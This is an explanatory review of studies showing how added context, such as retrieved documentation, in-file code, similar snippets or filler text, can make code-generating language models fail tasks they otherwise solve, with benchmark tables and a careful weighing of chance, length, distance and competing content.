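# How added context makes code-generating language models fail on tasks they solved without it

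## How added context reaches a code-generating model

Programmers use code-generating language models to complete a line, write a function from a description or change a whole project. The part of the model's input that states the coding task is the request. The tools around the model usually put other text in front of the request, such as library documentation, code from the same project (its repository), instruction files and earlier conversation. This added context often supplies facts that the model needs, but it can also make the model fail at a request that it would otherwise answer correctly.

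*CodeRAG-Bench* (Wang, Asai and colleagues, 2024), a large test of code generation with retrieved documents, includes a case of such harm. The task is to find the data that two series, `s1` and `s2`, have in common, where a series is a column of data in the Python library pandas. One line of code can do this by turning both series into sets and taking their intersection. But the search system had added several pieces of documentation to the prompt, including the entry for `join_segmentations(s1, s2)`, a function from an image-processing library that merges two ways of dividing up a picture. Its parameters happen to have the same names as the two series. The model's program imported that function, passed it the two series and returned the result, which is not their intersection.

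A context-induced failure is a task that a model solves with less material and fails when given more. Identifying one requires two results for the same task, so an average score cannot reveal it. In *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios*, Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who use the same term, had models write the next line of a file twice. The first prompt held only in-file context, which is the code before the target in the same file, and the second added code from other files. CodeLlama-7B, a small model from 2023, reproduced 290 Java lines exactly with the first prompt and 374 with the second. The net gain of 84 came from 227 lines that became right and 143 that became wrong, nearly half of those the model had got right before. The stronger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B rose from 844 to 1,052 but lost 99 lines it had previously got right.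 StarCoder2-7B's total on Python went from 55 to 54, with 30 successes lost and 29 gained. Each change of result, in either direction, is a flip.

These counts are somewhat strict, since an exact-match score rejects a correct line that differs from the developer's wording. The test-set prompts were also short, averaging about 1,100 tokens, so the effect does not require a very long prompt. *Repoformer* (2024), an earlier study of how models complete whole functions and calls to a project's own functions, found a similar split in four code models, with code from other files improving the output in about 20% of cases and damaging it in about another 20%.

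### Tokens, the context window and attention

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a common word, part of a rarer word, a bracket, or a run of spaces. A line of code is roughly ten tokens, so 6,000 tokens of code is a file of several hundred lines. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can process at once, including both the prompt and the model's output.

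Context windows have grown. In *Repository-Level Prompt Generation for Large Language Models of Code*, Shrivastava, Larochelle and Tarlow (2023) had to fit everything into 4,072 tokens when they worked with Codex, the model then behind the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. By 2024 several models accepted more than 100,000. But a model may not work reliably with as much context as it accepts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines effective context length as the largest context at which a model still meets a chosen reliability threshold on a given kind of work. A model that accepts 128,000 tokens and can find a single fact among them may still have a much shorter effective length for a code change that depends on how several files fit together.

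The model produces its answer one token at a time. Given the prompt, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one and appends it to the text, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. The pick is usually partly random, so the same prompt can yield a correct program on one run and a faulty one on the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is.

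The model also processes the prompt from left to right, so its internal representation of a token depends only on that token and those before it. If a function's description comes before the request, the model processes the description without any information about the task. It can connect the two only when it processes the tokens of the request and the new code.

Attention lets the model use earlier text as it writes code. At each position, the model assigns a weight to every token so far and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. When the model is about to write the arguments of a function call, it helps to put high weights on the line that lists the function's parameters. The weights in each attention operation add up to one, so giving some tokens more weight leaves less for the rest. The model performs many of these operations in parallel in each of many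 successive layers.

*DevEval* (2024), a benchmark of tasks from real repositories, notes that models typically learn to predict the next token of continuous text. A prompt that joins fragments of ten different files is less like the text they were trained on.

### Retrieval-augmented code generation

Some repositories are too large for even a large context window, and longer prompts are slower and more expensive. Retrieval-augmented code generation therefore searches a codebase or documentation for material relevant to the request and puts only that material in the prompt. The usual procedure has five steps.

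1. Index. Software cuts the files into chunks and stores them in searchable form. The cut can follow function boundaries, or a window of fixed size can slide down the file and ignore its structure. In a comparison of 864 configurations, Wu, Jahangirova and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Chunking Affect Retrieval-Augmented Code Completion?*, found that cutting by function did worse than every alternative, by 3.6 to 5.6 percentage points. An index also ages. Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, study snippets from an older state of a project, which may show a function with parameters that it no longer has.

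2. Search. The system compares a query with every chunk and keeps the best matches, often five or ten. The query is the request or the code just before the cursor. Some systems score a chunk by the words it shares with the query. Others use an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model computes for each text so that texts of similar meaning receive similar numbers.

3. Assemble the prompt. The system packs the matches into a token budget and normally puts them first, then the code of the current file, then the request. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Rivet*, work with budgets of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, and when space runs short they reduce a snippet to its signature (the line with its name and parameters) before they drop it.

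4. Generate. The model writes code from the assembled prompt.

5. Run the tests. The evaluator executes the program on prepared inputs and checks the results.

Search is a weak point because it selects chunks that resemble existing text, and these may not help the model write new code. In *Impact-driven Context Filtering For Cross-file Code Completion*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the probability that a small model gave to the correct code with and without each of the top ten retrieved chunks. About 15% of the chunks raised the probability by a set margin, 5.6% lowered it, and the rest made little difference. Almost 20% of the tasks had at least one harmful chunk.

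*What to Retrieve for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation?* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the repository context given to a model into three kinds. In-file context is the imports, class definitions and other functions that precede the target function in its file, and it requires no search. API information means the descriptions or code of existing functions that the target should call. Similar code means snippets that the search returns because they resemble the target function, though they may not do the same job. Other systems add official documentation, tutorials, programming forum posts, configuration files, or places elsewhere in the project that already call the target function.

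In *DocPrompting*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2022) argued sensibly for giving models documentation, because libraries grow and change faster than anyone can retrain a model, and human programmers cope by reading the manual. For a request to turn Python code into highlighted HTML, their system retrieved the entries for a highlighting library and two of its classes, and the model then wrote code that used both classes. On 100 Python problems with tests, retrieved documentation raised the share that the model CodeT5 solved at the first attempt by 2.85 percentage points, a relative gain of 52%, which implies a rise from roughly 5.5% to 8.3%. Zhou and colleagues had arranged the data so that every test problem used at least one function absent from the training set, which is where documentation is most likely to help.

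Later results support the general expectation that added context helps. On *EvoCodeBench* (2024), a set of tasks from real repositories, GPT-4 solved 7.3% at the first attempt from the request alone, and in-file context more than doubled that score. Without context, it invented a field in one task that depended on the project's cache directories. Wu and colleagues report that, on completions that call a project's own functions, retrieval raised the share of exactly correct lines from 34% to 46%, averaged over several small models, and that a larger retrieval budget helped further. The gain depends on what the model can already access. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026), which tested Gemini 3.1 Pro among other models, reports no gain when an agent can already read the source files.

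### Pass@k and the benchmarks

Most experiments on whole functions score programs by running them, and the standard measure is pass@k, the share of tasks for which at least one of k generated programs passes all the tests. Suppose a model writes five programs for each of four tasks. For task A all five pass, for task B only the third, for task C none, and for task D the first and the fourth. Pass@1, judged on the first program, is 50%, because A and D succeed. Pass@5 is 75%, because B also succeeds.

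The choice of k affects what counts as a context-induced failure. Under pass@5, a task that drops from five correct programs to one still counts as solved, so the measure misses a good deal of damage. Chance can also make a task look damaged when it isn't. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3, all five fail about 17% of the time (0.7⁵), so two runs with an identical prompt will show a pass followed by a failure about one time in seven. A change from pass to fail is therefore weak evidence of harm from context until an experimenter compares the rate of such changes with the noise floor, which is the amount of apparent change that random sampling produces on its own.

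Five benchmarks recur in this literature:

- HumanEval, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), has 164 hand-written problems, each of which asks for one self-contained function and comes with 7.7 tests on average.
- CoderEval has 230 Python and 230 Java tasks from real open-source projects.
- RepoExec, from *On the Impacts of Contexts on Repository-Level Code Generation* (2024), asks for functions that depend on other code in a repository, and supplies that code in the prompt.
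- LiveCodeBench collects problems from coding websites, choosing those that appeared after the training data of the models under test ends.
- SWE-bench gives the model a real issue report from a GitHub project and asks for edits to the project's files that make its tests pass.

HumanEval's problems need no outside material, which makes the benchmark useful for experiments that add some. RepoExec's problems do need outside material, and in its evaluation models sometimes rewrote a function that the prompt already contained. Pan and colleagues were still using RepoExec in October 2026, with GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini among their models.

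### One insertion, four changes

In a hypothetical project, a model is asked to write `invoice_total`, a function that must call an existing currency converter. The short prompt puts a description of the converter directly above the request, and the model's program passes its tests. The model's program fails when 6,000 tokens of code from the file where `invoice_total` belongs are inserted between the description and the request.

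The prompt is now 6,000 tokens longer, and the distance between the description and the request, measured in tokens, has grown from almost nothing to 6,000. The file also adds competing content, perhaps an older conversion helper with a similar name and different parameters. It may also increase the number of pieces the model has to use. If the file defines its own class for sums of money, the new function now has to work with that class as well as match the description.

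Swapping the file code for blank filler removes the last two changes. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, show what can happen even then. A model that solved a one-line arithmetic problem failed it after they inserted 25,000 spaces between the problem and the repeated question. It restated the given values correctly, including the one it needed, and then declared that value unknown. Yet the spaces changed length and distance together, so the example cannot separate those two. Other arrangements of the currency prompt separate different pairs:

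| Insertion into the short prompt | Length | Distance | Competing content | Pieces to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File code between description and request | rises | rises | added | may rise |
| File code above the description | rises | unchanged | added | may rise |
| Blank filler between description and request | rises | rises | none | unchanged |
| Blank filler above the description | rises | unchanged | none | unchanged |

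The top row shows the arrangement that results when a system puts API information first and keeps the file's code next to the request. Gu and colleagues used this order when they found tasks that their models passed with only API information but failed after in-file context was added. All four quantities can change at once in such a prompt, so the failure alone does not identify its cause.

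## Tasks passed with one kind of information and failed with two

An experiment on which kinds of repository context help a model write a whole function is the source of the prompt order that puts API information first, then in-file context, then the request. Gu and colleagues circulated the study in March 2025, and it later entered the research track of the 2026 International Conference on Software Engineering with essentially the same abstract. They tested two small models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, so the scores are for older systems. The design remains useful because it varies each kind of context separately.

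### Eight prompts for every task

In-file context, API information and similar code can each be present or absent, which gives eight prompts. Gu and colleagues tested both models with all eight on the 355 tasks of RepoExec and 230 tasks of CoderEval, and had each model write five programs for each task and prompt.

For similar code, they searched the repository with embeddings and kept the five closest snippets. For API information, they supplied exactly the functions that the correct solution calls. No real search system has that list, and it gives the model part of the solution. The scores with API information are therefore closer to an upper limit for good retrieval than to what a working tool would achieve.

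Pass@1, in percent, came out as follows.

| Added to the request | CoderEval, GPT-4o mini | CoderEval, Gemini 1.5 Flash | RepoExec, GPT-4o mini | RepoExec, Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.26 | 17.39 | 16.62 | 16.90 |
| In-file context | 30.43 | 23.04 | 29.01 | 30.99 |
| Similar code | 20.00 | 13.48 | 16.90 | 17.18 |
| API information | 25.65 | 22.61 | 25.63 | 26.20 |
| In-file context and similar code | 14.35 | 13.91 | 22.53 | 24.22 |
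| In-file context and API information | 36.52 | 25.22 | 37.75 | 38.59 |
| Similar code and API information | 22.17 | 19.13 | 25.36 | 27.32 |
| All three | 19.57 | 22.17 | 29.86 | 32.67 |

In-file context was the most useful single addition for all four scores, and combining it with API information gave the best results. Similar code alone made little difference to three of the scores and lowered Gemini's score on CoderEval by about four points.

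Similar code did much more harm when the prompt already included in-file context. On CoderEval, GPT-4o mini solved 42 tasks from the bare request, 70 with in-file context, and 33 with in-file context and similar code. At least 37 tasks that it had solved with in-file context therefore failed when the five similar snippets were added. That drop of 16.1 percentage points is too large to be explained by random sampling, because the typical random error in the difference (its standard error) is at most 3.8 points. Adding similar code to the best prompt was about as harmful, reducing the number of solved tasks from 84 to 45.

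Gu and colleagues attribute the damage to the kind of task. A tool that completes a few lines can often find nearly the same lines elsewhere in the project, but a project seldom has another function that does the same job as the one the model must write. The closest snippets then look like the target function but do something else, and the model may copy their behaviour.

Two published retrieval systems also did badly in this experiment. RepoCoder searches the repository, has the model draft the function, and then searches again with the draft as its query. RLCoder trains its search model with rewards for finding snippets that make the correct code more probable. With GPT-4o mini on CoderEval, RepoCoder scored 14.35% and RLCoder 16.52%, both below the 18.26% the model scored with no added context.

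### How the gains combine

A simple sum measures whether two kinds of context, A and B, help as much together as their separate gains would predict:

interaction = score(A and B) − score(A) − score(B) + score(nothing)

The result is zero when the separate gains add up exactly, and negative when the combination falls short of them. For GPT-4o mini on CoderEval, in-file context added 12.17 points to the score of the bare request and similar code added 1.74. If those gains had added up, the combination would have scored 32.17%. It scored 14.35%, so the interaction is −17.82. For in-file context and API information the predicted score is 37.82% and the actual score was 36.52%, an interaction of −1.30. The same calculation for every pair gives these values in percentage points:

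| Pair | CoderEval, GPT-4o mini | CoderEval, Gemini 1.5 Flash | RepoExec, GPT-4o mini | RepoExec, Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-file context and similar code | −17.82 | −5.22 | −6.76 | −7.05 |
| In-file context and API information | −1.30 | −3.04 | −0.27 | −1.70 |
| Similar code and API information | −5.22 | +0.43 | −0.55 | +0.84 |

Each value combines four noisy scores, so its standard error can reach five or six points on CoderEval and somewhat over four on RepoExec. Only −17.82 is far outside that range on its own. However, the interaction between in-file context and similar code is clearly negative in all four columns, while the interaction between in-file context and API information stays close to zero.

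An interaction near zero might seem to mean that adding in-file context to API information harms no tasks. It doesn't, because the sum mixes several kinds of task. Take the tasks that the model fails from the bare request, with API information as A and in-file context as B:

| Result with A | Result with B | Result with both | Contribution to the sum | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fail | fail | pass | +1 | The task needs both |
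| pass | fail | pass | 0 | A is enough, and B does no harm |
| pass | pass | pass | −1 | Either one is enough |
| pass | fail | fail | −1 | B makes a solved task fail |

Each context-induced failure lowers the sum by one, and each task that needs both pieces of information raises it by one, so a benchmark with fifteen of each would have an interaction of zero. The sum also falls by one when a task passes with either piece alone and still passes with both, because the additive prediction counts that task twice. An interaction of −1.30 could therefore occur with no lost tasks or with many.

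Some of the help that in-file context gives is API information, so the two overlap harmlessly. Gu and colleagues checked whether the in-file context already contained the functions that the target had to call, leaving out every task that the model could solve from the bare request. With GPT-4o mini on CoderEval, in-file context was enough for 8 of the 17 tasks (47%) where it contained all the needed functions, and for 29 of the 143 (20%) where it contained none. API information alone was also enough for 5 of those 8 tasks and 8 of those 29. The 47% is based on only 17 tasks, and on RepoExec the corresponding rates were much closer, at 28.0% and 24.5%.

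### The same comparisons on newer models

No published study appears to repeat all eight conditions on newer models. Several repeat parts of the design, and they provide stronger evidence that in-file context and API information help than that retrieval can hurt performance.

The nearest rerun is by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph*, who used CoderEval and included GPT-4o mini among their models. Le-Anh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Treat Code as Natural Language*, used RepoExec and DevEval with GPT-4.1 mini and two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder. The pass@1 scores of the two retrieval systems, in percent, differ a good deal between the studies:

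| Study | Benchmark and model | No context | RepoCoder | RLCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | CoderEval, GPT-4o mini | 18.26 | 14.35 | 16.52 |
| Liu and colleagues | CoderEval, GPT-4o mini | 20.78 | not tested | 34.78 |
| Liu and colleagues | CoderEval, DeepSeek-v3.2 | 24.00 | not tested | 42.17 |
| Le-Anh and colleagues | RepoExec, GPT-4.1 mini | 21.58 | 22.20 | 38.14 |
| Le-Anh and colleagues | DevEval, GPT-4.1 mini | 19.72 | 17.48 | 29.46 |

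The first two rows use the same model, benchmark and retrieval method, yet RLCoder scores more than twice as high in one as in the other. Liu and colleagues put the retrieved code into their own prompt template and set the temperature to zero, so that the model always chose the most probable token. Either difference might matter, and neither study tests either one separately. RLCoder's failure to beat an empty prompt therefore looks specific to one set-up.

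Slightly more evidence supports RepoCoder's poor result. On DevEval, it scored lower than no context at pass@1 with both GPT-4.1 mini and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. At pass@5 it scored higher with both models (25.70% against 24.71% for GPT-4.1 mini), so whether it helped or hurt depended on k.

The newer studies also found that similar code can work well with other material. Liu and colleagues combined ten similar functions with functions that the model had picked out by following calls through the project. GPT-4o mini scored 20.78% with neither, 34.00% with similar code only, 33.83% with the traced functions only, and 40.35% with both. The interaction is −6.70, meaning the combined gain was 6.70 points less than the sum of the separate gains, as one would expect if the two sources often help with the same tasks. With the newer Qwen3-Coder-30B, the interaction was −10.61, and the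 combination again scored highest, at 49.48%.

Le-Anh and colleagues saw a similar pattern, and one of their examples shows how the two sources complement each other. When the target was `snake_case_to_camel`, which converts one naming style to another, their dependency search found the functions that the target should call. A word-matching search found the reverse conversion, `camel_case_to_snake`, whose body shows how to call them. They also found that similar code helped far more when the index kept whole functions together. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 16.67% of DevEval at the first attempt with such an index and 8.46% with fixed-size chunks. Wu and colleagues found the opposite for line completion.

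Neither study retested in-file context with similar snippets, the pair that did the most harm, because neither varied in-file context on its own. More recent evidence supports the finding that in-file context helps. *PolyCodeEval* (2026), a benchmark covering several programming languages, had models write the same function with and without related code. In the first case, the model wrote the whole file, with the project's other functions, interfaces and implementations as context, and the evaluators extracted the target function and tested it. Related code raised the pass rate for both models. *PolyCodeEval* also gave coding agents a skeleton of the repository instead of an empty workspace. The skeleton helped them meet the functional requirements, but its structure could cause more builds to fail.

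Based on their results, Gu and colleagues designed AllianceCoder, a retrieval system that leaves out similar code. A language model first writes a plain description of every function in the repository. When a request arrives, the model breaks it into steps and describes the functions that each step might call, splitting any description that seems to cover several functions. For each of these descriptions, the system retrieves the repository function with the closest description, then adds the retrieved functions to the in-file context and the request.

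AllianceCoder improved pass@1 by 10–20% over existing approaches, although the models tended to request more functions than the target needed. With Gemini on CoderEval, even perfect API information would have raised pass@3 and pass@5 by only about 5% over in-file context alone. A later system, *TICoder* (2026), was compared with AllianceCoder on CoderEval and DevEval, using GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. AllianceCoder was consistently the strongest of the older methods, and *TICoder* beat it by 22.76% in its best case, GPT-4o mini on DevEval. On average, combining in-file context with predicted API information has continued to work well.

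### The tasks that in-file context lost

To see where in-file context hurt performance, Gu and colleagues compared the sets of tasks solved under pass@5. Most tasks that passed with only one kind of information also passed with both. Few tasks passed with in-file context alone but failed with both, and they attributed these cases mainly to randomness.

In three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, however, a notable number of tasks passed with API information alone and failed when the prompt also included in-file context. The exception was GPT-4o mini on RepoExec. These failed tasks tended to have much longer prompts than the tasks that passed in both settings. Gu and colleagues concluded that excessive input length can make a model fail a task that it could solve with one kind of information.

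Their argument has these steps:

1. Some tasks pass with API information alone and fail when in-file context joins it.
2. Randomness cannot explain all of these failures.
3. The failing tasks have much longer prompts than the tasks that pass both ways.
4. API information comes first in the prompt, so in-file context separates it from the request.
5. Text near the start of a very long prompt may have less influence on what the model writes.
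6. Excessive length therefore causes the failures.

The conclusion is that length causes the failures, but the reason given just before it concerns distance. Moving the API information would help if the model loses track of it because 6,000 tokens of file code come after it, but if the problem is the total amount of text, only cutting text would help. Neither remedy would apply if the cause were chance or competing content.

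### Chance

Suppose that a model solves a task on 20% of its attempts, whatever else is in the prompt. It fails five attempts in a row with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If the task passes in the run with API information, it then has one chance in three of failing in the run with both kinds, even though in-file context made no difference to it. The risk depends heavily on the success rate:

| Success rate per attempt | At least one pass in five | No pass in five | A pass in one run, then none in the next |
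|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 59% | 24% |
| 20% | 67% | 33% | 22% |
| 30% | 83% | 17% | 14% |
| 50% | 97% | 3% | 3% |

Chance losses come almost entirely from tasks the model rarely solves. The gap between pass@1 and pass@5 roughly indicates how many such tasks there are. On CoderEval with API information, GPT-4o mini solved 59 tasks at the first attempt and 76 within five, so 17 needed more than one attempt. If the model had a 20% chance of solving each of those 17 per attempt, it would fail five or six of them in a second run of five attempts by chance alone.

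Gu and colleagues argue against chance as the explanation because the model failed with the combined prompt on few of the tasks it had solved with in-file context, but on more of those it had solved with API information. The argument is reasonable, since both sets were tested in the same run with the combined prompt and bad luck in that run would affect both. It works best if the two sets contain similar shares of rarely solved tasks, as they do on CoderEval. GPT-4o mini needed a retry for 17 of the 87 tasks it solved with in-file context, nearly the same share as with API information, and Gemini's shares were also close.

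On RepoExec with Gemini, 31 of the 124 tasks solved with API information depended on a retry, compared with 17 of the 127 solved with in-file context. Chance alone would therefore cause more failures among the tasks solved with API information when the model was given both kinds, which is the pattern Gu and colleagues observed. This makes chance a fairly good explanation for at least some of the losses on RepoExec, though it is unlikely to explain all the losses on CoderEval.

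A direct check would run the API-only prompt a second time and count how many tasks fail. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, did something similar for exam and factual questions. They put 10,000 tokens of nonsense words before each question and collected 20 answers with the words and 20 without. To estimate how much change chance alone would produce, they resampled the 20 answers without the words into artificial "with" and "without" groups and measured the difference between them. They then subtracted that difference from the change in the real data.

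Real flips remained after this correction. The average accuracy of GPT-5.5, the steadiest of the models that answered without reasoning first, moved by less than one point on every dataset. But its success rate on individual questions in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, moved up or down by an average of 4.9 points beyond what chance would produce. On the worst-affected tenth of those questions, its success rate fell by 12.2 points. These were not coding tasks, and made-up words are a poor substitute for a source file. Still, the result makes it plausible that a model can get much worse at a few tasks while its average accuracy hardly changes, and that this happens even in models much newer than GPT-4o mini.

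Zhang and colleagues also found that when a model answered a question inconsistently without added words, its answers tended to change more with them. The rank correlation was a modest 0.21 once they used separate samples to measure inconsistency and change. The lost tasks could therefore have longer prompts even if length had no effect on any of them. If functions in large files are harder to write, the model will solve them less reliably and lose them by chance more often.

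### Competing content

In-file context contains other functions, classes and imports, and some of them may look like the right ones to use. Liu and colleagues describe a case from PyFilesystem, a Python library for working with files. The target function, `iteratepath`, splits a file path into its components and should first call `normpath` to tidy the path. A retrieval system supplied a similar function, `parts`, and the model reused it. But `parts` represents a path slightly differently, so the program was wrong. All three functions are in the same file, so in-file context could supply both the function the model needed and the one it wrongly reused.

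The CoderEval scores suggest that the content of added context matters as well as its length. With in-file context alone, GPT-4o mini scored 30.43%. Adding API information raised its score to 36.52%, while adding similar code lowered it to 14.35%. Both additions lengthen the prompt, so length alone would not predict a gain from one and a large loss from the other. The comparison is imperfect because the five snippets of similar code may well have been longer than the API information.

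Competing content could also explain the link between lost tasks and long prompts, because a longer file usually defines more functions that the model could confuse with the right one. Reading the failed programs would help show whether this happened. A call to a plausible but wrong function from the file would suggest competing content, while a program that ignores the API information and reimplements the function would be easier to explain by distance.

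### Length and distance

In the prompt order that Gu and colleagues used, each added token of in-file context also moves the API information one token further from the request. Comparisons of short and long prompts in this design therefore can't separate the effect of prompt length from the effect of that distance.

The comparison was also between different tasks. Functions in long files may belong to more complicated projects, have more dependencies or have vaguer descriptions, and any of these could make the model fail. The model solved all of these tasks at least once with API information alone, but that doesn't establish how reliably it could solve them.

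*ProgramDistill* (2026), a benchmark with tasks drawn from interactive web apps, shows how misleading such a comparison can be. Its deeper tasks require an agent to combine more repairs that depend on one another. From the shallowest tasks to those at depth 8, the median prompt grew from 47,500 to 107,500 tokens per step, while the mean score fell from 83.4% to 23.1%. However, scores also fell with depth among runs with similar prompt sizes, and across runs of the same task, larger prompts went with slightly better scores (a correlation of +0.11). These agents worked through many steps, so the result does not carry over directly to a single prompt for one function. It does show why an experimenter has to match prompts for length, or tasks for difficulty, before attributing a drop in scores to either.

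The tasks lost on CoderEval are good evidence that adding useful information can make a model fail. They do not show whether length, distance or competing content was responsible, because Gu and colleagues did not reorder their prompts or match them for length. Du and colleagues tested length more directly, on problems that included HumanEval's programming tasks.

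## The effect of prompt length alone

A pure length effect is the drop in performance that would remain if added context changed only the prompt's length. To demonstrate one, an experimenter has to show that the prompt still contains everything the model needs, that the model can find it, and that nothing in the added text competes with it. The experimenter also has to keep the distance between the needed information and the start of the model's output fixed.

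In October 2025, Du and colleagues tried to meet these conditions with several controls. They took problems that models can often solve from a short prompt, split each into two parts and added as many as 30,000 tokens of filler. Most of their experiments used two small open models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, with advertised context windows of 128,000 and 32,000 tokens. The problems came from HumanEval, GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and their own task, Variable Summation, which lists the values of 50 variables and asks for the sum of three.

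The HumanEval prompts began with the function's signature and description and ended with only a general instruction. The filler went in between, so it separated the request from the model's answer. Coding tools normally put the request last, so most of these experiments don't match the layout such tools use.

### Recitation as a test of retrieval

To check whether a model could find the needed text, Du and colleagues had it copy both parts of the problem word for word. Any difference from the original scored zero. With 30,000 tokens of essays between the parts, Llama copied 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems exactly, the same number as with no filler, but its accuracy fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. On HumanEval with 15,000 tokens of essays, it copied about 95% of the problems exactly but solved 16.4%, down from 57.3%.

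This test is strict about copying, but it does not quite establish what happened when the model failed. The copying and the solving were separate runs, and only the copying prompt told the model to go back to the earlier text. A model that can reproduce a function's description may still use it poorly while writing the function. The score also depends on how well the model follows the copying instruction. Mistral's rate of exact copies on HumanEval rose from 81.5% with no filler to 98.2% with 15,000 tokens of filler, which is hard to explain as better retrieval.

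### Four kinds of filler

Du and colleagues first inserted essays by the programmer and investor Paul Graham between the two parts of each problem. The essays could distract the model as well as lengthen the prompt. In the second experiment, they replaced the essays with whitespace, which has almost no content. In the third, they moved the whitespace in front of the whole problem to keep the distance between the two parts fixed.

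The fourth experiment returned the filler to the middle and masked it, so the model could not attend to those tokens. Masking keeps the filler from distracting the model but leaves the tokens numbered as they would be in a long prompt. The model therefore processes the final instruction as if 30,000 tokens separated it from the description.

The table gives the fall in the HumanEval score, in percentage points, from starting scores of 57.3% for Llama and 34.8% for Mistral.

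| Filler | Llama, 7,500 tokens | Llama, 15,000 | Llama, 30,000 | Mistral, 7,500 tokens | Mistral, 15,000 | Mistral, 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays between the parts | 20.1 | 40.9 | 47.6 | 17.7 | 23.8 | 34.8 |
| Whitespace between the parts | 12.2 | 12.8 | 31.7 | 4.9 | 6.7 | 11.0 |
| Whitespace before both parts | 7.9 | 12.2 | 18.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Masked tokens between the parts | 22.0 | 16.5 | 50.0 | 8.5 | 10.4 | 7.9 |

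Essays caused the largest losses at most lengths, and Mistral solved no tasks with 30,000 tokens of them. The two whitespace rows differ only in the distance between the description and the instruction. Llama lost 31.7 points when 30,000 spaces separated the two and 18.3 when the spaces came first, so distance probably accounts for part of the loss at that length. At 15,000 tokens the two losses were almost equal.

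Du and colleagues ran every experiment once. With 164 problems, the standard error of a difference between two independent runs can reach 5.5 points, so a single drop of less than about ten points could be due to chance. Most of Mistral's drops with whitespace or masking are that small. The evidence from MMLU is firmer because the sample is larger. With 30,000 tokens of whitespace before the problem, Llama's MMLU score fell by 19.4 points and Mistral's by 10.1.

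The discussion of the masking result also gives the wrong figure for Llama's HumanEval loss with whitespace, 19.4 points instead of the 31.7 in the detailed results. The 19.4 figure is the MMLU loss just mentioned, so this looks like a copying error.

### What masking changes

The most striking result is Llama's fall from 57.3% to 7.3% with 30,000 masked tokens. This is odd because Llama lost less when it could attend to the whitespace. If masking only removed distraction, it should have done no more harm than visible whitespace.

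*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) offers an explanation based on the position numbers that a model uses to compute attention weights. Liu deleted the filler, advanced the position numbers by its length, and confirmed on a Llama model that this matched ordinary masking. A masked prompt is therefore a short prompt with a large jump in its position numbers, something a model never encounters in training.

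To measure the effect of that jump, Liu hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long prompt and had the model complete the code. With 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, such as random words or one repeated sentence, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 96–99% of the time. When Liu masked the same filler, accuracy fell to 48–54%.

Liu also repeated the masking experiment on MMLU and found losses of 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens, so Du and colleagues' measurements were replicated on other models. Their interpretation is less certain, because whitespace, which they chose as the least distracting filler, was by far the most harmful in a comparison at 4,096 tokens. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% on MMLU with no filler, 57.5% with visible neutral text, 53.9% with masked text and 36.0% with whitespace. Long runs of spaces are probably an unusual input in themselves.

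Liu did not test visible neutral text on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens, so such text could still reduce accuracy at 30,000 tokens on questions that require reasoning. Nearly all of Liu's models had 3 billion parameters or fewer, and none of the tasks involved code.

### Older closed models

Du and colleagues also placed whitespace between the two parts for three commercial models, whose scores fell much less. On HumanEval, GPT-4o scored 68.3% with no filler, lost nothing at 7,500 or 15,000 tokens, and lost 3.1 points at 30,000. Gemini 2.0 scored 86.0% with no filler and lost 11.0 points at 7,500 tokens but only 1.8 at 30,000, so its results are poor evidence for an effect of length.

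The results for Claude need more caution. The rows for HumanEval and Variable Summation are identical, starting at 90.2% and falling by 0.6, 5.4 and 4.8 points. The numbers almost certainly belong to HumanEval, because all four scores match whole numbers of its 164 problems (90.2% is 148), while every other Variable Summation score is a whole percentage. The table also labels the model Claude 3.5, while the text calls it Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

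Claude's MMLU score fell from 82.2% by 67.6 points at 30,000 tokens. Outside Claude's MMLU results, no closed model lost more than 11 points. The text gives Gemini's 8.6-point gain on GSM8K at 30,000 tokens, but the table lists it at 15,000. Du and colleagues did not run the copying test on these models, partly because the models sometimes refused to recite text from a long prompt, so perfect retrieval is an assumption here.

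### Reciting before solving

If long prompts cause failures, shortening the prompt should help even when the model can already find what it needs. Du and colleagues tested this by having the model copy out the relevant parts of the long prompt, then giving the same model a fresh, short prompt containing only the copied text and the question. For the `invoice_total` task, the model would copy the currency converter's description and then write the function without the 6,000 tokens of file code in its prompt.

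On GSM8K with essays as filler, the remedy raised Mistral's score from 35.5% to 66.7% at 26,250 tokens. It also raised the score from 70.6% to 76.2% when there was no filler to remove, so part of the gain came from something other than removing filler. GPT-4o gained less on RULER, a standard long-context benchmark. On the harder of two question-answering tasks, its score rose from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000 tokens and from 63.2% to 65.4% at 128,000. On the easier task, its score at 128,000 tokens stayed at 88.2%.

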